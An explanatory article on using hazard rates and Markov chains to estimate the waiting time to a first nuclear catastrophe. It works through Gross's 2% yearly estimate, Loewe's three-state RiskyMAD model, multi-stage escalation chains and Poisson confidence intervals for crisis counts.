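# Markov chain models of rare crises: from yearly hazard rates to the expected time to a first catastrophe

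## Hazard rates, probabilities and waiting times

Markov chain models of rare crises are used to estimate how long the world may go before a first catastrophe, such as a large nuclear war. A modeller starts with the rate at which dangerous crises begin and the chance that a crisis ends in disaster, then calculates the chance of catastrophe within any given number of years and the average wait. A Markov chain moves at random between a few states, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Engineers use the same mathematics to model the failure of machine parts, and physicists use it to model the decay of atoms. The simplest model of this kind leaves out crises and describes only how long a single danger, equally strong every year, takes to strike.

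In Ghose's 2026 Live Science interview, *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, puts the chance of nuclear war at 2% a year and the "expected lifetime" at about 35 years. Gross called the 2% a crude estimate. He had doubled a post-Cold War figure of 1%, reasoning that the arms-control treaties have since disappeared and much else has got worse. The 35 years follows arithmetically from the 2%, but "expected lifetime" is the wrong term for it. In probability theory an expected lifetime is an average, and the average wait at 2% a year is 50 years. The median is about 35 years, the time by which the probability that war has occurred reaches one half.

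Gross has used both "half-life" and "mean lifetime" for his estimate. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* describes a March lecture in which he spoke of the "half-life of humanity", which is the right term for 35 years. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*, he told the interviewer that his two sons' "mean lifetime" might be 35 years. In a July press release from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026), an annual gathering of laureates and young scientists, he again used the half-life, now 34 years. Live Science's editors added a bracketed note that explains the expected lifetime as an average but says the calculation resembles the one for a radioactive half-life, which is a median. The article on game theory explains Gross's figure as an even chance that the human species will be extinct, but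 his 2% is a chance of war.

### From a constant hazard to a waiting time

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate is usually written λ. The cryptographer Martin Hellman points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on the risks of nuclear deterrence, that "the probability of a nuclear war" makes no sense until one names a period. A hazard rate has the unit "per year", so it is not a probability and can be larger than 1. For example, a crisis that lasts a month on average ends at a rate of 12 per year.

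Let S(t), the survival function, be the probability that no war has happened by time t. At the start S is 1. During a short interval dt the chance of war is λ dt, provided that none has come before, so

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − λ dt).

S therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, dS/dt = −λS. Only one function does this and starts at 1:

S(t) = e^(−λt),

where e is the constant 2.718. A waiting time with this survival function has an exponential distribution. According to NIST's *Exponential*, a page in an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, no other distribution has a constant failure rate. Anyone who assumes the same risk every year, with no change as time passes, has already chosen the exponential, whether they meant to or not.

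Setting e^(−λt) equal to one half gives a median waiting time of t = ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ, where ln is the natural logarithm. For λ = 0.02 that is 34.7 years. If 2% is instead the chance of war within each whole year, the chance of no war is 0.98^34 = 0.503 after 34 years and 0.98^35 = 0.493 after 35, so it reaches one half at about 34.3 years. This difference probably explains why Gross's figure appears sometimes as 34 and sometimes as 35.

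The mean waiting time is the integral of the survival function over all future time, a calculation that lecture notes from Auburn University apply to machine parts. The survival function is the probability that no war has happened yet, so adding it up over the years gives the expected number of years before the first war. The integral of e^(−λt) from zero to infinity is 1/λ, so the mean at 2% a year is 50 years.

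The mean wait is longer than the median because a few very long waits pull it up. Of a thousand worlds that each face a hazard of 2% a year, about half have had their first war by year 35, but some 135 are still at peace after a century and 18 after two centuries. Those 135 worlds account for about 20 of the 50 years in the mean.

Some of Gross's phrases are stronger than a 2% yearly hazard would justify. He told Ghose that the chances of living another 50 years are "very small", that humanity's chance of lasting 100 years is also very small, and that its chance of lasting 200 is "infinitesimal". At that hazard, the chance of no war is 37% over 50 years, 14% over 100 and just under 2% over 200. The 50-year figure is low for the survival of a civilization, but few people would call it very small.

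The mean lifetime of a child, which Gross was describing to his interviewer at Scientific American, differs somewhat from both figures. If a child would otherwise live to exactly 85 and dies if war comes, as Gross assumes, the mean lifetime is (1 − e^(−85λ))/λ, which is about 41 years at 2% and about 57 years at 1%. This is shorter than the mean wait because the child dies at 85 even if peace lasts longer. For the 1% case Gross gave 67 years, slightly below the median wait of 69. *The world needs you* (Konsevych, 2026) reports that at Lindau he rounded it to 70 and correctly described it as the time over which the chance of survival falls to about one half.

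### Quiet years, and the most likely year

A constant hazard has a consequence that many people find odd. Suppose that thirty years go by without a war. The chance of a further t quiet years is then

S(30 + t)/S(30) = e^(−λ(30 + t))/e^(−30λ) = e^(−λt),

exactly the chance that the world had of t quiet years at the outset. The mean wait is still 50 years, counted from the new date, and the median is still 35. Mathematicians call this property memorylessness. Gross's own comparison is with the decay of an atom, and it is a good one: an atom that has sat unchanged for a billion years is no nearer to decay than a fresh one of the same kind. People are different, because their hazard of dying rises with age, and an eighty-year-old has fewer years ahead than a newborn.

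If the yearly hazard is known, memorylessness means that a long peace makes war neither overdue nor less likely. Gross parodies the belief that it makes war less likely as "We've never had any nuclear war; we're never gonna have it". In practice nobody knows the hazard, so years without war are evidence about its size, though not about any change in it. Hellman counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and calculates the chance of getting through them without nuclear war as roughly one in a thousand at a hazard of 10% a year and 13% at 3%. The same calculation gives 26% for Gross's figure of 2% and 52% for 1%, so the long peace is strong evidence against a hazard of 10% but only weak evidence for 1% over 2%.

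When the average wait for a war is 50 years, the first war is more likely to come in year one than in any later year. People often assume instead that it is most likely around year 50 and that the early decades are fairly safe. The density of the exponential distribution, λe^(−λt), gives the relative likelihood of the first war at each moment. It is highest at time zero and falls steadily from there, as ReliaSoft's *The Exponential Distribution*, a help page for reliability engineers, describes. For the first war to come in year 50, the world must first go 49 years without one, and the chance of that is only 37%. The chance of war in year 50 itself is then 2%, as in any other year. The chance that the first war falls in year 50 is therefore about 0.74%, against 2% for year one. The chance that it falls in the first decade is 18%, against 8% for the fifth.

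War next year is unlikely, though more likely than a first war in any other single year. Even with a mean wait of 50 years, the risk begins immediately. The chance of war is almost 10% within five years and 63% within 50. For any constant hazard λ, the chance of an event within the mean wait is 63%, because the survival function at t = 1/λ equals e^(−1), or 37%. In an industrial example from NIST with a failure rate of 0.01 per hour, 63% of the parts have likewise failed by the mean lifetime of 100 hours. The standard deviation of an exponential wait equals its mean, so Gross's result, if quoted as an average, should be given as 50 years with a standard deviation of 50 years.

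Headlines can easily omit this spread. NDTV, an Indian news outlet, summarized Gross as warning that humanity could face an existential catastrophe "within roughly 35 years". Without the words "with probability one half", the number looks like a deadline. Gross was more careful at Lindau, where Konsevych quotes him saying that the true figure could be less or more than 34 years. He was talking about his ignorance of the hazard, but the date of the war would be almost as uncertain even if the hazard were known perfectly.

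### Converting between rates and probabilities

Forecasters seldom quote hazards. They give the chance of an event within a year or by some date, and a modeller has to translate. Write p for the annual probability, the chance of at least one event within a year, and P for the chance over T years. With a constant hazard the conversions are:

- hazard to annual probability: p = 1 − e^(−λ)
- annual probability to hazard: λ = −ln(1 − p)
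- annual probability to the chance over T years: P = 1 − (1 − p)^T, which equals 1 − e^(−λT)
- chance over T years to hazard: λ = −ln(1 − P)/T

For small risks, the hazard rate and the annual probability are nearly equal. A hazard of 0.02 per year gives an annual probability of 1.98%, and an annual probability of 2% corresponds to a hazard of 0.0202 per year. The gap widens as the rates grow. A hazard of 0.1 per year gives an annual probability of 9.5%, and a hazard of 1 gives 63%. A crisis that ends at a rate of 12 per year will almost certainly end within a year.

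The third conversion is where mental arithmetic tends to fail. Fifty years at 2% do not add up to certainty, because a war in year 20 uses up the chance of a first war in year 40. Multiplying the yearly chances of *no* war avoids the double counting: 0.98 to the power of 50 is 0.36, so the chance of war is 64%. (Starting from a hazard of exactly 0.02 gives the 63% above.)

Hellman applies this to a child born today with a life expectancy of about 85 years. At 1% a year, the child has a 57% chance of living through a nuclear war, whereas simple addition would give 85%. Hellman considers the 1% estimate right only to within an order of magnitude, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. The lifetime risk is 25% at the low end and 92% at the high end. A ninefold difference in the yearly rate becomes a less than fourfold difference over a lifetime because a probability cannot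 exceed 1. Hellman concludes that a crude estimate is good enough for his purpose, since even his lowest rate gives the child a one-in-four chance of seeing a nuclear war.

The table gives the conversions for Hellman's three rates, Gross's 2%, and the 10% that the long peace makes improbable, with each rate taken as a hazard.

| Hazard per year | Annual probability | Chance over 20 years | Chance over 85 years | Median wait | Mean wait |
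|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 0.33% | 6% | 25% | 208 years | 300 years |
| 1% | 0.995% | 18% | 57% | 69 years | 100 years |
| 2% | 1.98% | 33% | 82% | 35 years | 50 years |
| 3% | 2.96% | 45% | 92% | 23 years | 33 years |
| 10% | 9.5% | 86% | over 99.9% | 7 years | 10 years |

The fourth conversion makes forecasts with different horizons comparable. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. Over about twenty years, the specialists' answer implies a hazard of −ln(0.95)/20, or 0.26% a year, and the superforecasters' answer implies −ln(0.99)/20, or 0.05% a year. Gross's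 hazard of 2% a year would amount to a 33% chance over the same period. It is about eight times the specialists' hazard and about forty times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap may arise because the survey excludes nuclear wars that kill fewer than 10 million people.

The specialists' 0.26% converts to a mean wait of 390 years, but that number is suspect because the respondents gave a judgement about two decades and the formula extrapolates it to four centuries.

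In some surveys, the same people gave estimates for several horizons, which allows a rough test of whether they think in terms of a constant hazard. In a 2022 forecasting tournament summarized by Williams and colleagues, twelve specialists estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth. Their median estimates were 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, equivalent to yearly hazards of 0.11%, 0.12% and 0.11%. A 2005 survey of 79 security specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack at 10% over five years and 20% over ten, or yearly hazards of 2.1% and 2.2%. With a constant hazard, the five-year estimate would have implied 19% over ten years. A constant hazard is evidently a fair summary of such opinions, though it may also be what people assume when they have no idea which decades will be most dangerous.

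### Why one hazard is not enough

Hellman defends a constant rate in more or less this way. He grants that the danger has varied a great deal in the past, but argues that because we have "little or no idea" when future periods of high risk will occur, a model that treats all years alike is the only practical choice. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in the 66 years, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. If so, the hazard during that month was about eighty times the long-run average.

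On this view, catastrophe arises through crises, and most of the time no such crisis is under way, so the risk is not a steady 2% a year. An average over calm and crisis can still give a usable waiting time, but it can't distinguish rare, very dangerous crises from frequent, mostly harmless ones. Nor can it show how much a policy would help if it prevented crises, or if it made them easier to survive. The average is also hard to check, because the catastrophe has never happened. Historians can count past crises, even if they disagree about which ones qualify. Hellman suggests that analysts might even estimate only the rate of major crises, to answer the objection that they are putting numbers on something without precedent. To get from that rate to a waiting time for war, a model needs a crisis state between peace and catastrophe, with its own rate for each way out.

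## A chain with three states: calm, crisis and catastrophe

The smallest model that separates crises from their outcomes has three states: calm, crisis and catastrophe. *RiskyMAD* (Loewe, 2026) describes one that is simple enough to solve by hand. Laurence Loewe, formerly of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the paper on his own website and names the AI model Claude as a co-author. The paper's numbers therefore have only the support that Loewe gives them, but the model's structure is conventional. *A Generalized Framework for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering* (Nardin, Marelli and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same three states (undamaged, damaged and collapsed) in an example about a building in an earthquake zone.

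### States and rates

Loewe calls his states Risky, MAD and Dead. Risky is the present condition of the world, with nuclear weapons on alert and no nuclear war. MAD, named after "mutually assured destruction", is a crisis in which nuclear war is close. Dead is accidental nuclear winter, meaning the cooling, crop failure and famine that would follow a nuclear exchange started by error or uncontrolled escalation. A nuclear war too small to cause a global winter does not count as Dead, so Loewe's catastrophe is narrower than the nuclear war Gross had in mind.

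The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which a jump can happen at any moment and each possible jump has its own rate. Grassi's (2026) thesis, *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous–Time Finite State Space Games*, describes how to build one. The chain stays in each state for an exponentially distributed time, whose rate is the sum of the rates of all the jumps out of that state. It then makes one of those jumps, each with a probability proportional to its rate.

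All the rates fit into one table, the generator matrix. Each row is the present state and each column is the state that comes next. With Loewe's base rates, in units of "per year", the table is:

| From \ to | Calm | Crisis | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Crisis | 6 | −9 | 3 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state, so every row adds up to zero. The bottom row is all zeros because catastrophe is an absorbing state, meaning that nothing leads out of it. Loewe's code also contains an exit from calm to a permanently safe state, but its rate is zero in the base model.

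Loewe sets the crisis rate a at 0.1 per year, or one crisis for every ten years of calm, based on four incidents in the forty years of the Cold War. The de-escalation rate b is 6 per year and the escalation rate c is 3 per year, and both apply only during a crisis. Crises therefore end at a total rate of b + c = 9 per year and last a ninth of a year on average, or about 40 days. The probability q that a crisis escalates to catastrophe is c/(b + c) = 3/9, or one in three, a value Loewe takes from his own theory of how complex systems fail.

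Crisis lengths vary a good deal in this model. Loewe compares his 40-day average with the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis, and 27% of the model's crises end within 13 days. The length of a crisis has no bearing on how it ends, because the two exit rates keep the same ratio throughout. A two-day crisis is as likely to end in catastrophe as a three-month one. Few historians would accept that as a description of real crises, but it makes the mathematics very easy.

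### The mean wait

To find the average time to catastrophe, one writes an equation for each state by asking what happens at the next jump. These are called first-step equations. Let T be the mean wait starting from calm and U the mean wait starting from within a crisis. From calm, the world waits 1/a years on average for a crisis, and from then on the expected wait is U:

T = 1/a + U.

From within a crisis, the world waits 1/(b + c) years on average for the crisis to end. With probability c/(b + c) it ends in catastrophe and nothing is left to wait for. With probability b/(b + c) it ends in calm, and the whole wait T begins again:

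U = 1/(b + c) + T × b/(b + c).

Putting the second equation into the first gives

T × c/(b + c) = 1/a + 1/(b + c),

and multiplying both sides by (b + c)/c gives

T = (b + c)/(ac) + 1/c.

With Loewe's rates, this is 9/0.3 + 1/3, or 30.3 years. The mean wait from within a crisis, U, is 20.3 years, because it leaves out the average of ten years of calm before the first crisis. Grassi states the same equations for a chain of any size.

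Counting crises gives the same result. If each crisis has a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe, the average number of crises up to and including the last is three. Each crisis follows an average of ten years of calm and lasts an average of 40 days, so the expected time to catastrophe is three times 10.11 years, or 30.3 years. This argument uses only the average lengths of calm and crisis, so the mean would be the same if every crisis lasted exactly 40 days. The exponential assumption affects how the waits spread around the mean.

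The expected time to catastrophe for a world already in crisis is 20.3 years, but hardly any such worlds wait about that long, because the figure averages two very different outcomes. One third of them meet catastrophe within weeks or months, and the other two thirds return to calm, from which the expected time is 30.3 years.

RiskyMAD has no direct route from calm to catastrophe. Nardin and colleagues include one in their model because a strong enough earthquake can flatten an undamaged building. The nuclear equivalent would be a surprise attack, or a false alarm in peacetime that led straight to a launch. Loewe counts false alarms as crises, including the one in September 1983, when Soviet early-warning systems reported American missiles that did not exist. Adding a direct route with a rate of 0.001 per year would lower the mean wait for a catastrophe only from 30.3 to 29.4 years. The direct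 route would matter much more if crises were rarer or less likely to end in catastrophe.

### The chance of survival, year by year

A mean says little about the chance of catastrophe by a given date, for which one needs the survival function S(t). Let x(t) be the probability that the world is calm at time t and y(t) the probability that it is in crisis. Calm loses probability at rate a and regains it from crises that de-escalate. Crisis gains what calm loses, and loses probability through both exits:

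dx/dt = −ax + by

dy/dt = ax − (b + c)y.

The survival function is the sum x + y. Equations of this kind have solutions built from exponentials e^(st). Inserting one into both equations gives (s + a)(s + b + c) = ab, which simplifies to

s² + (a + b + c)s + ac = 0.

For Loewe's rates the equation is s² + 9.1s + 0.3 = 0, and its two roots are −0.0331 and −9.07. The survival function is therefore a mixture of a slow exponential and a fast one. Two facts about the start fix the proportions. S begins at 1, and its slope there is zero, because a calm world must enter a crisis before it can suffer a catastrophe. The result is

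S(t) = 1.0037 e^(−0.0331t) − 0.0037 e^(−9.07t).

The second term practically vanishes within about six months. After that, the hazard of catastrophe is nearly constant at 0.0331 per year, which is the model's effective hazard. The median wait for a catastrophe is 21.1 years, and the chance of one in the first year is 2.90%.

Loewe gives a different figure for the first year. He multiplies the crisis rate by the escalation probability to get a hazard of a × q = 0.0333 per year, which he converts to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.0333), or 3.3%. He uses this shortcut to check his simulations, in which about one run in forty (2.5%) ended within a year. He attributes the difference partly to the small number of runs and partly to the shortcut, which treats crises as instantaneous. The shortcut is good enough for most purposes, but the exact solution shows where it is inaccurate.

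Most of the gap between 3.3% and 2.90% comes from a delay. The two-term formula for S(t) is also the survival function of the sum of two independent exponential waits, the first with a mean of 30.2 years and the second with a mean of 40 days. These are roughly the wait for the fatal crisis to begin and the length of that crisis. A catastrophe in the first year requires a crisis that both begins and escalates within the year, so a crisis that starts in late December usually comes too late. This effectively shortens the first year to about 325 days, which accounts for 0.35 of the 0.38 percentage points. The rest arises because the effective hazard is 0.0331 rather than 0.0333, mainly because no new crisis can start while one is under way. The delay occurs only at the start, so the chance of catastrophe in every later year, given none so far, is higher, at 3.25%.

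The table compares the shortcut with the exact results from both starting points.

| Chance of catastrophe within | Shortcut | Exact, starting in calm | Exact, starting in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.28% | 0.08% | 17.6% |
| 1 year | 3.3% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| 10 years | 28.3% | 27.9% | 51.8% |
| 50 years | 81.1% | 80.8% | 87.2% |
| 100 years | 96.4% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Median wait | 20.8 years | 21.1 years | 8.9 years |
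| Mean wait | 30.0 years | 30.3 years | 20.3 years |

If the world starts in calm, the shortcut gives more than three times the correct chance of catastrophe over one month but is almost exact over a decade. It is useless over short periods if the world starts in crisis, because the chance of catastrophe in the first year is then 35% and the median time to catastrophe is less than half the mean.

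### Why rare crises give an almost exponential wait

Adding a crisis state produces nearly the same exponential curve as a single constant hazard. Mathematicians have known for decades that this happens in a wide class of models. The standard early account is Keilson's short book on reliability, *Markov Chain Models* (1979). In *Markov chains with almost exponential hitting times*, Aldous (1982) proved that if a chain settles quickly into its long-run behaviour, the time until it first reaches a rarely visited set of states is approximately exponential, and he gave an explicit bound on the error.

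Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability*, explain why the time to a rare failure is approximately exponential. Reliability theorists divide a system's states into good and bad. If the system takes a long time to reach a bad state but returns quickly to a good state from anywhere in between, nearly every excursion towards failure ends with a return. Each return is a fresh start, because the future of a Markov chain depends only on its present state. The system's history is therefore a long run of independent excursions, each with a tiny chance of reaching a bad state, followed by one that reaches it quickly. The number of excursions follows a geometric distribution, like the number of rolls of a die before the first six, and this distribution is close to exponential when the chance per excursion is very small.

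RiskyMAD fits this description only in part. Its crises do end quickly, in 40 days compared with a wait of 30 years. But each crisis has a one-in-three chance of being fatal, so there are only three crises on average, which is not a long run. The wait for a catastrophe is still close to exponential because the calm periods are themselves exponential. When each of a series of exponential waits has the same chance of being the last, their total is exactly exponential, however few there are. The wait for a catastrophe departs from this only because it also includes the time spent in crises, which is short.

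Suppose instead that crises came exactly ten years apart, and that each still had a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe. The mean wait would still be about 30 years, but the world would be safe for the first ten, whereas an exponential wait with the same mean gives a 26% chance of catastrophe within nine. Now suppose that a crisis came every 0.3 years, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe. The mean is again 30 years, but catastrophe now takes a hundred crises on average, and the wait is almost exponential even though the crises are evenly spaced. Keilson proved a general result of this kind for regenerative processes, which repeatedly start afresh, and *Rarity and exponentiality* (2005) extends it. Munteanu proves a version for machines that are repaired quickly, where long "free" periods alternate with short "busy" ones and the system can fail only during a busy period.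 If free periods are read as calm and busy periods as crises, this is close to the assumption behind RiskyMAD.

Fernandez and colleagues quote a bound by Aldous and Brown on how far the wait for a first catastrophe can depart from an exponential one. It depends on the relaxation time, a measure of how long the influence of the starting state takes to fade. If R is the relaxation time divided by the mean wait, the survival function never differs by more than R/(1 + R) from that of an exponential wait with the same mean. The theorem requires a chain that can get from any state to any other, so one has to add a way back from catastrophe, which doesn't change the wait for the first one. If that return is immediate, RiskyMAD's relaxation time is 1/(a + b), or 60 days. The mean wait is about 30 years, so the error is at most about half a percentage point at any date. The bound applies to a world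 that starts in the chain's long-run mixture of calm and crisis. For a world that starts in calm, the exact solution gives a largest error of about 0.35 percentage points.

The wait for catastrophe is exactly exponential if the chain starts from its quasi-stationary distribution, which is the mix of calm and crisis among worlds that have so far escaped catastrophe, once the effect of the start has worn off. *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs* (Berestycki, Hermon and Teyssier, 2026), which refines the Aldous–Brown bound, begins from this fact. In RiskyMAD, 98.9% of these surviving worlds are calm at any moment and 1.1% are in crisis. A surviving world therefore spends about four days a year in crisis, on average, when it faces a hazard of 3 per year. The effective hazard is the share of time spent in crisis multiplied by that hazard, or 0.0331 per year. The hazard during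 a crisis is about 90 times this average. Hellman's guess about the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis implies a similar factor of eighty, though he reached his figure in a different way.

The approximation is inaccurate when crises last a long time. Suppose that a and q stay the same but a crisis lasts eleven years on average, as in a long confrontation (b = 0.06 and c = 0.03). The shortcut still gives a mean wait of 30 years, but the true mean is 63 years, because the expected three crises now take up 33 years. The exact chance of catastrophe in the first decade is 8.5%, while the shortcut gives 28% and an exponential with the correct mean gives 15%. The relaxation time is now more than six years, and the Aldous–Brown bound rises to about ten percentage points. Berestycki and colleagues note that such bounds are uninformative once the mean wait is no longer than the relaxation time.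 In the chain of Nardin and colleagues, an engineer has to keep all the exponential terms when the gap between the slow root and the next one is small. In RiskyMAD the fast root is 274 times the slow one, so a single term is enough after the first few months.

### From three states to four

RiskyMAD treats a crisis as one state, whether the countries involved are exchanging diplomatic notes or fighting. Matthew Bunn, who teaches nuclear policy at Harvard, separates the two in his September lecture slides, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026). He draws a path with four stages: peace, crisis, conflict and nuclear use. He argues for reducing the risk at every step, using different means. Preventing crises depends mainly on foreign policy. Keeping a crisis from becoming a conflict takes a mixture of deterrence, negotiation and reassurance, and keeping a conflict from going nuclear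 depends more heavily on deterrence.

Bunn gives no rates, but his path is easily turned into a Markov chain. Let u₀, u₁ and u₂ be the rates of moving up from peace to crisis, from crisis to conflict and from conflict to nuclear use, and let d₁ and d₂ be the rates of stepping back from crisis to peace and from conflict to crisis. A chain that moves only between neighbouring states is called a birth-and-death process, because the size of a population changes in the same way, one birth or one death at a time. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) finds its mean waits one step at a time. Let Mₙ be the mean time to climb from state n to state n + 1 for the first time, counting any steps back along the way. Then

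M₀ = 1/u₀

M₁ = 1/u₁ + (d₁/u₁) × M₀

M₂ = 1/u₂ + (d₂/u₂) × M₁,

and the mean time from peace to nuclear use is the sum of the three. The ratio d₁/u₁ is the average number of times that the world falls back to peace before a crisis finally becomes a conflict, and each time it must wait M₀ for a new crisis. If the chain stops at the second line, with u₀ = a, d₁ = b and u₁ = c, the sum is the formula for RiskyMAD.

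Applying Loewe's rates to both middle states illustrates the effect of the extra stage, though the numbers are only an example. A crisis then has a one-in-three chance of becoming a conflict, and a conflict has a one-in-three chance of going nuclear before it subsides into a crisis. M₀ is 10 years, M₁ is 20.3 and M₂ is 41, so the mean wait is 71.3 years. The chance of nuclear use per crisis is one in seven. This is higher than the one in nine given by multiplying the two chances, because a conflict that subsides into a crisis can flare up again. If conflicts ended directly in peace, the chance would be one in nine and the mean wait would be 91.3 years, 20 years longer. Bunn's diagram doesn't specify whether a conflict that cools returns to crisis or to peace.

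Bunn calls preventing crises the "key step", and with these numbers, halving the rate at which crises begin lengthens the mean wait the most, from 71 to 141 years. Halving the rate at which crises become conflicts raises it to 132 years, and halving the rate at which conflicts go nuclear raises it to 112. The calculation doesn't account for how hard each rate would be to halve.

For a path with any number of stages, there is a closed formula in *Optimizing the Throughput of Particulate Streams Subject to Blocking* (2018), where the catastrophe is a clogged channel. Give the first state a weight w₀ = 1 and each later state the weight

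wₙ = (u₀ × u₁ × … × uₙ₋₁)/(d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ).

The weights are in proportion to the time that the chain would spend in each state if it could never reach the last one. The mean time from the first state to state N is then the sum, over n from 0 to N − 1, of

(w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)/(uₙ × wₙ).

If the chain can also skip stages, as when a conflict ends directly in peace, one goes back to the first-step equations. In matrix form, delete the row and column for catastrophe from the generator matrix and call what remains Q_T. The mean waits from all the other states are then

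−Q_T⁻¹ × 1,

where 1 is a column of ones. A computer solves this at once for hundreds of states. The harder task is to find a number for every arrow, and each new stage of Bunn's path adds two.

### What the model takes for granted

Nardin and colleagues list four assumptions behind the simple constant-hazard method that earthquake engineers use. Events are independent, their rate never changes, the process has no memory, and the building returns to its original condition immediately after each event. Their Markov chain relaxes the last assumption by letting repairs take time, so the damaged building can be hit again before they are finished. RiskyMAD likewise improves on the shortcut a × q only by letting crises take time, and it keeps the other three assumptions.

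Because the chain has no memory, a world emerging from its tenth crisis faces the same risks in the model as a calm world that has never had one. Real crises have lasting effects, such as grievances, new weapons and new precautions. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. A modeller can represent these effects by adding states, such as a "calm with hotline" state with a lower crisis rate, but must then estimate the rates for each added state.

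Loewe considers the objection that learning could lower the crisis rate. He replies that any positive crisis rate eventually leads to catastrophe, so anyone who relies on learning must show that the rate falls to exactly zero. Even if this is right, it concerns only whether catastrophe comes, not when. Learning that halved the crisis rate would double the wait to 60 years, a large improvement by any ordinary standard. Loewe himself expects the crisis rate to rise and therefore considers his median wait optimistic, but his equations include neither a rise nor a fall in the rate.

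Assuming a single kind of crisis can give the right distribution of the wait for a catastrophe even when some crises are more dangerous than others. Suppose half of all crises have a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe and the other half have a one in fifteen chance. The average is still one in three. If chance alone decides which kind comes next, and both kinds last equally long, the distribution of the wait is the same as if every crisis had a one in three chance. The difference would still matter to a policymaker, because preventing one crisis of the more dangerous kind would be worth preventing nine of the other.

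Loewe observes that his parameters depend on what counts as a crisis. A historian who counts every false alarm will find a high crisis rate and a low probability that each crisis escalates to catastrophe, while one who counts only confrontations like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 will find a low rate and a high probability. Either pair of numbers can give a sensible waiting time, because the effective hazard is close to the crisis rate multiplied by the escalation probability. Combining the first historian's rate with the second's probability would give a hazard far higher than either historian's estimate.

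## How often crises occur: estimating a rate from a handful of events

The crisis rate is hard to estimate precisely, although it looks like the easiest of RiskyMAD's inputs to find because historians can count past crises. Loewe's count of four in forty years is consistent with a wide range of rates, and other people who reviewed much the same history have counted one, two or sixty.

### From a count to an interval

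If crises begin independently of one another at a constant rate a, they form a Poisson process. The number that begin in T years then has a Poisson distribution with mean μ = aT, and the probability of exactly n crises is

e^(−μ) × μⁿ/n!,

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. RiskyMAD's crises follow this pattern almost exactly, because they are so short. The rate that makes the observed count most probable is n/T, which is why dividing crises by years is the natural estimate.

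Chance has a large effect on counts this small. If the true rate is 0.1 crises per year, a forty-year period will have exactly four crises only 20% of the time. It will have two or fewer 24% of the time, and seven or more 11% of the time.

This uncertainty is usually expressed as a confidence interval, and the standard one for Poisson counts dates from Garwood in 1936. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compares it with the main alternatives and recommends it to physicists. The upper limit is the mean at which a count of four or fewer has a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the mean at which a count of four or more has a 2.5% chance. A table in McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives these limits as 10.24 and 1.09. Dividing by forty years gives rates of 0.256 and 0.027 per year, or about one crisis every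 four years and one every 37.

Software finds the limits from the chi-square distribution, in a formula that Zielinski (2021) states in general form:

lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2n)/(2T)

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2n + 2)/(2T),

where χ²(p; k) is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom stays below with probability p. Teaching notes from McGill University contrast this method with the familiar "estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error". For four crises in forty years, the familiar method gives 0.002 to 0.198, too low at both ends. For a single crisis its lower limit is negative, which no rate can be.

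The 95% describes the method, not the particular interval. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 and the Cold War could be rerun many times. Garwood's interval would miss the true rate only in the 4% of runs with no crises or with nine or more, so it would contain the true rate in the other 96%. (McMaster University notes that the percentage is always above 95%, because counts are whole numbers.) Porter answers the objection that nobody repeats such measurements by noting that the calculation doesn't require it. He also insists that the interval only describes what was observed. To say that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.027 and 0.256, one needs an opinion about the rate formed before the count.

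More crises would narrow the interval only slowly. The relative error of a count of n crises is about 1/√n, which is 50% for four crises and 10% for a hundred. At a rate of 0.1 per year, it would take about a thousand years to observe a hundred crises.

### One event, and none

Hellman counts only one major crisis in the 66 years from 1955, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His estimated rate is therefore 0.015 per year, with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.084. The record is compatible with anything from one such crisis every 12 years to one every 2,600 years.

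Hellman scales his count up to fifteen major crises in a thousand years. He argues that at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war, so the risk of war is unlikely to be as low as 0.1% a year. But the exact interval around his fifteen runs from 0.4 to 84. At the lower end his argument fails, because a thousand years would more likely than not pass without another crisis like Cuba. Hellman calls his reasoning a "simple statistical argument" and suggests asking experts for a probability distribution of the rate instead.

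Even a count of zero gives an upper limit. At rate a, the chance of no events in n years is e^(−an), which falls to 5% when a × n reaches ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n per year, a result known as the rule of three. (McMaster's table has 3.69 instead of 3 because it uses 2.5% rather than 5% for the upper limit.) Drug regulators rely on this rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. If none of the 300 patients in a trial has a stroke, the result rules out a stroke risk above 1%, but the risk could still be zero or 0.5%.

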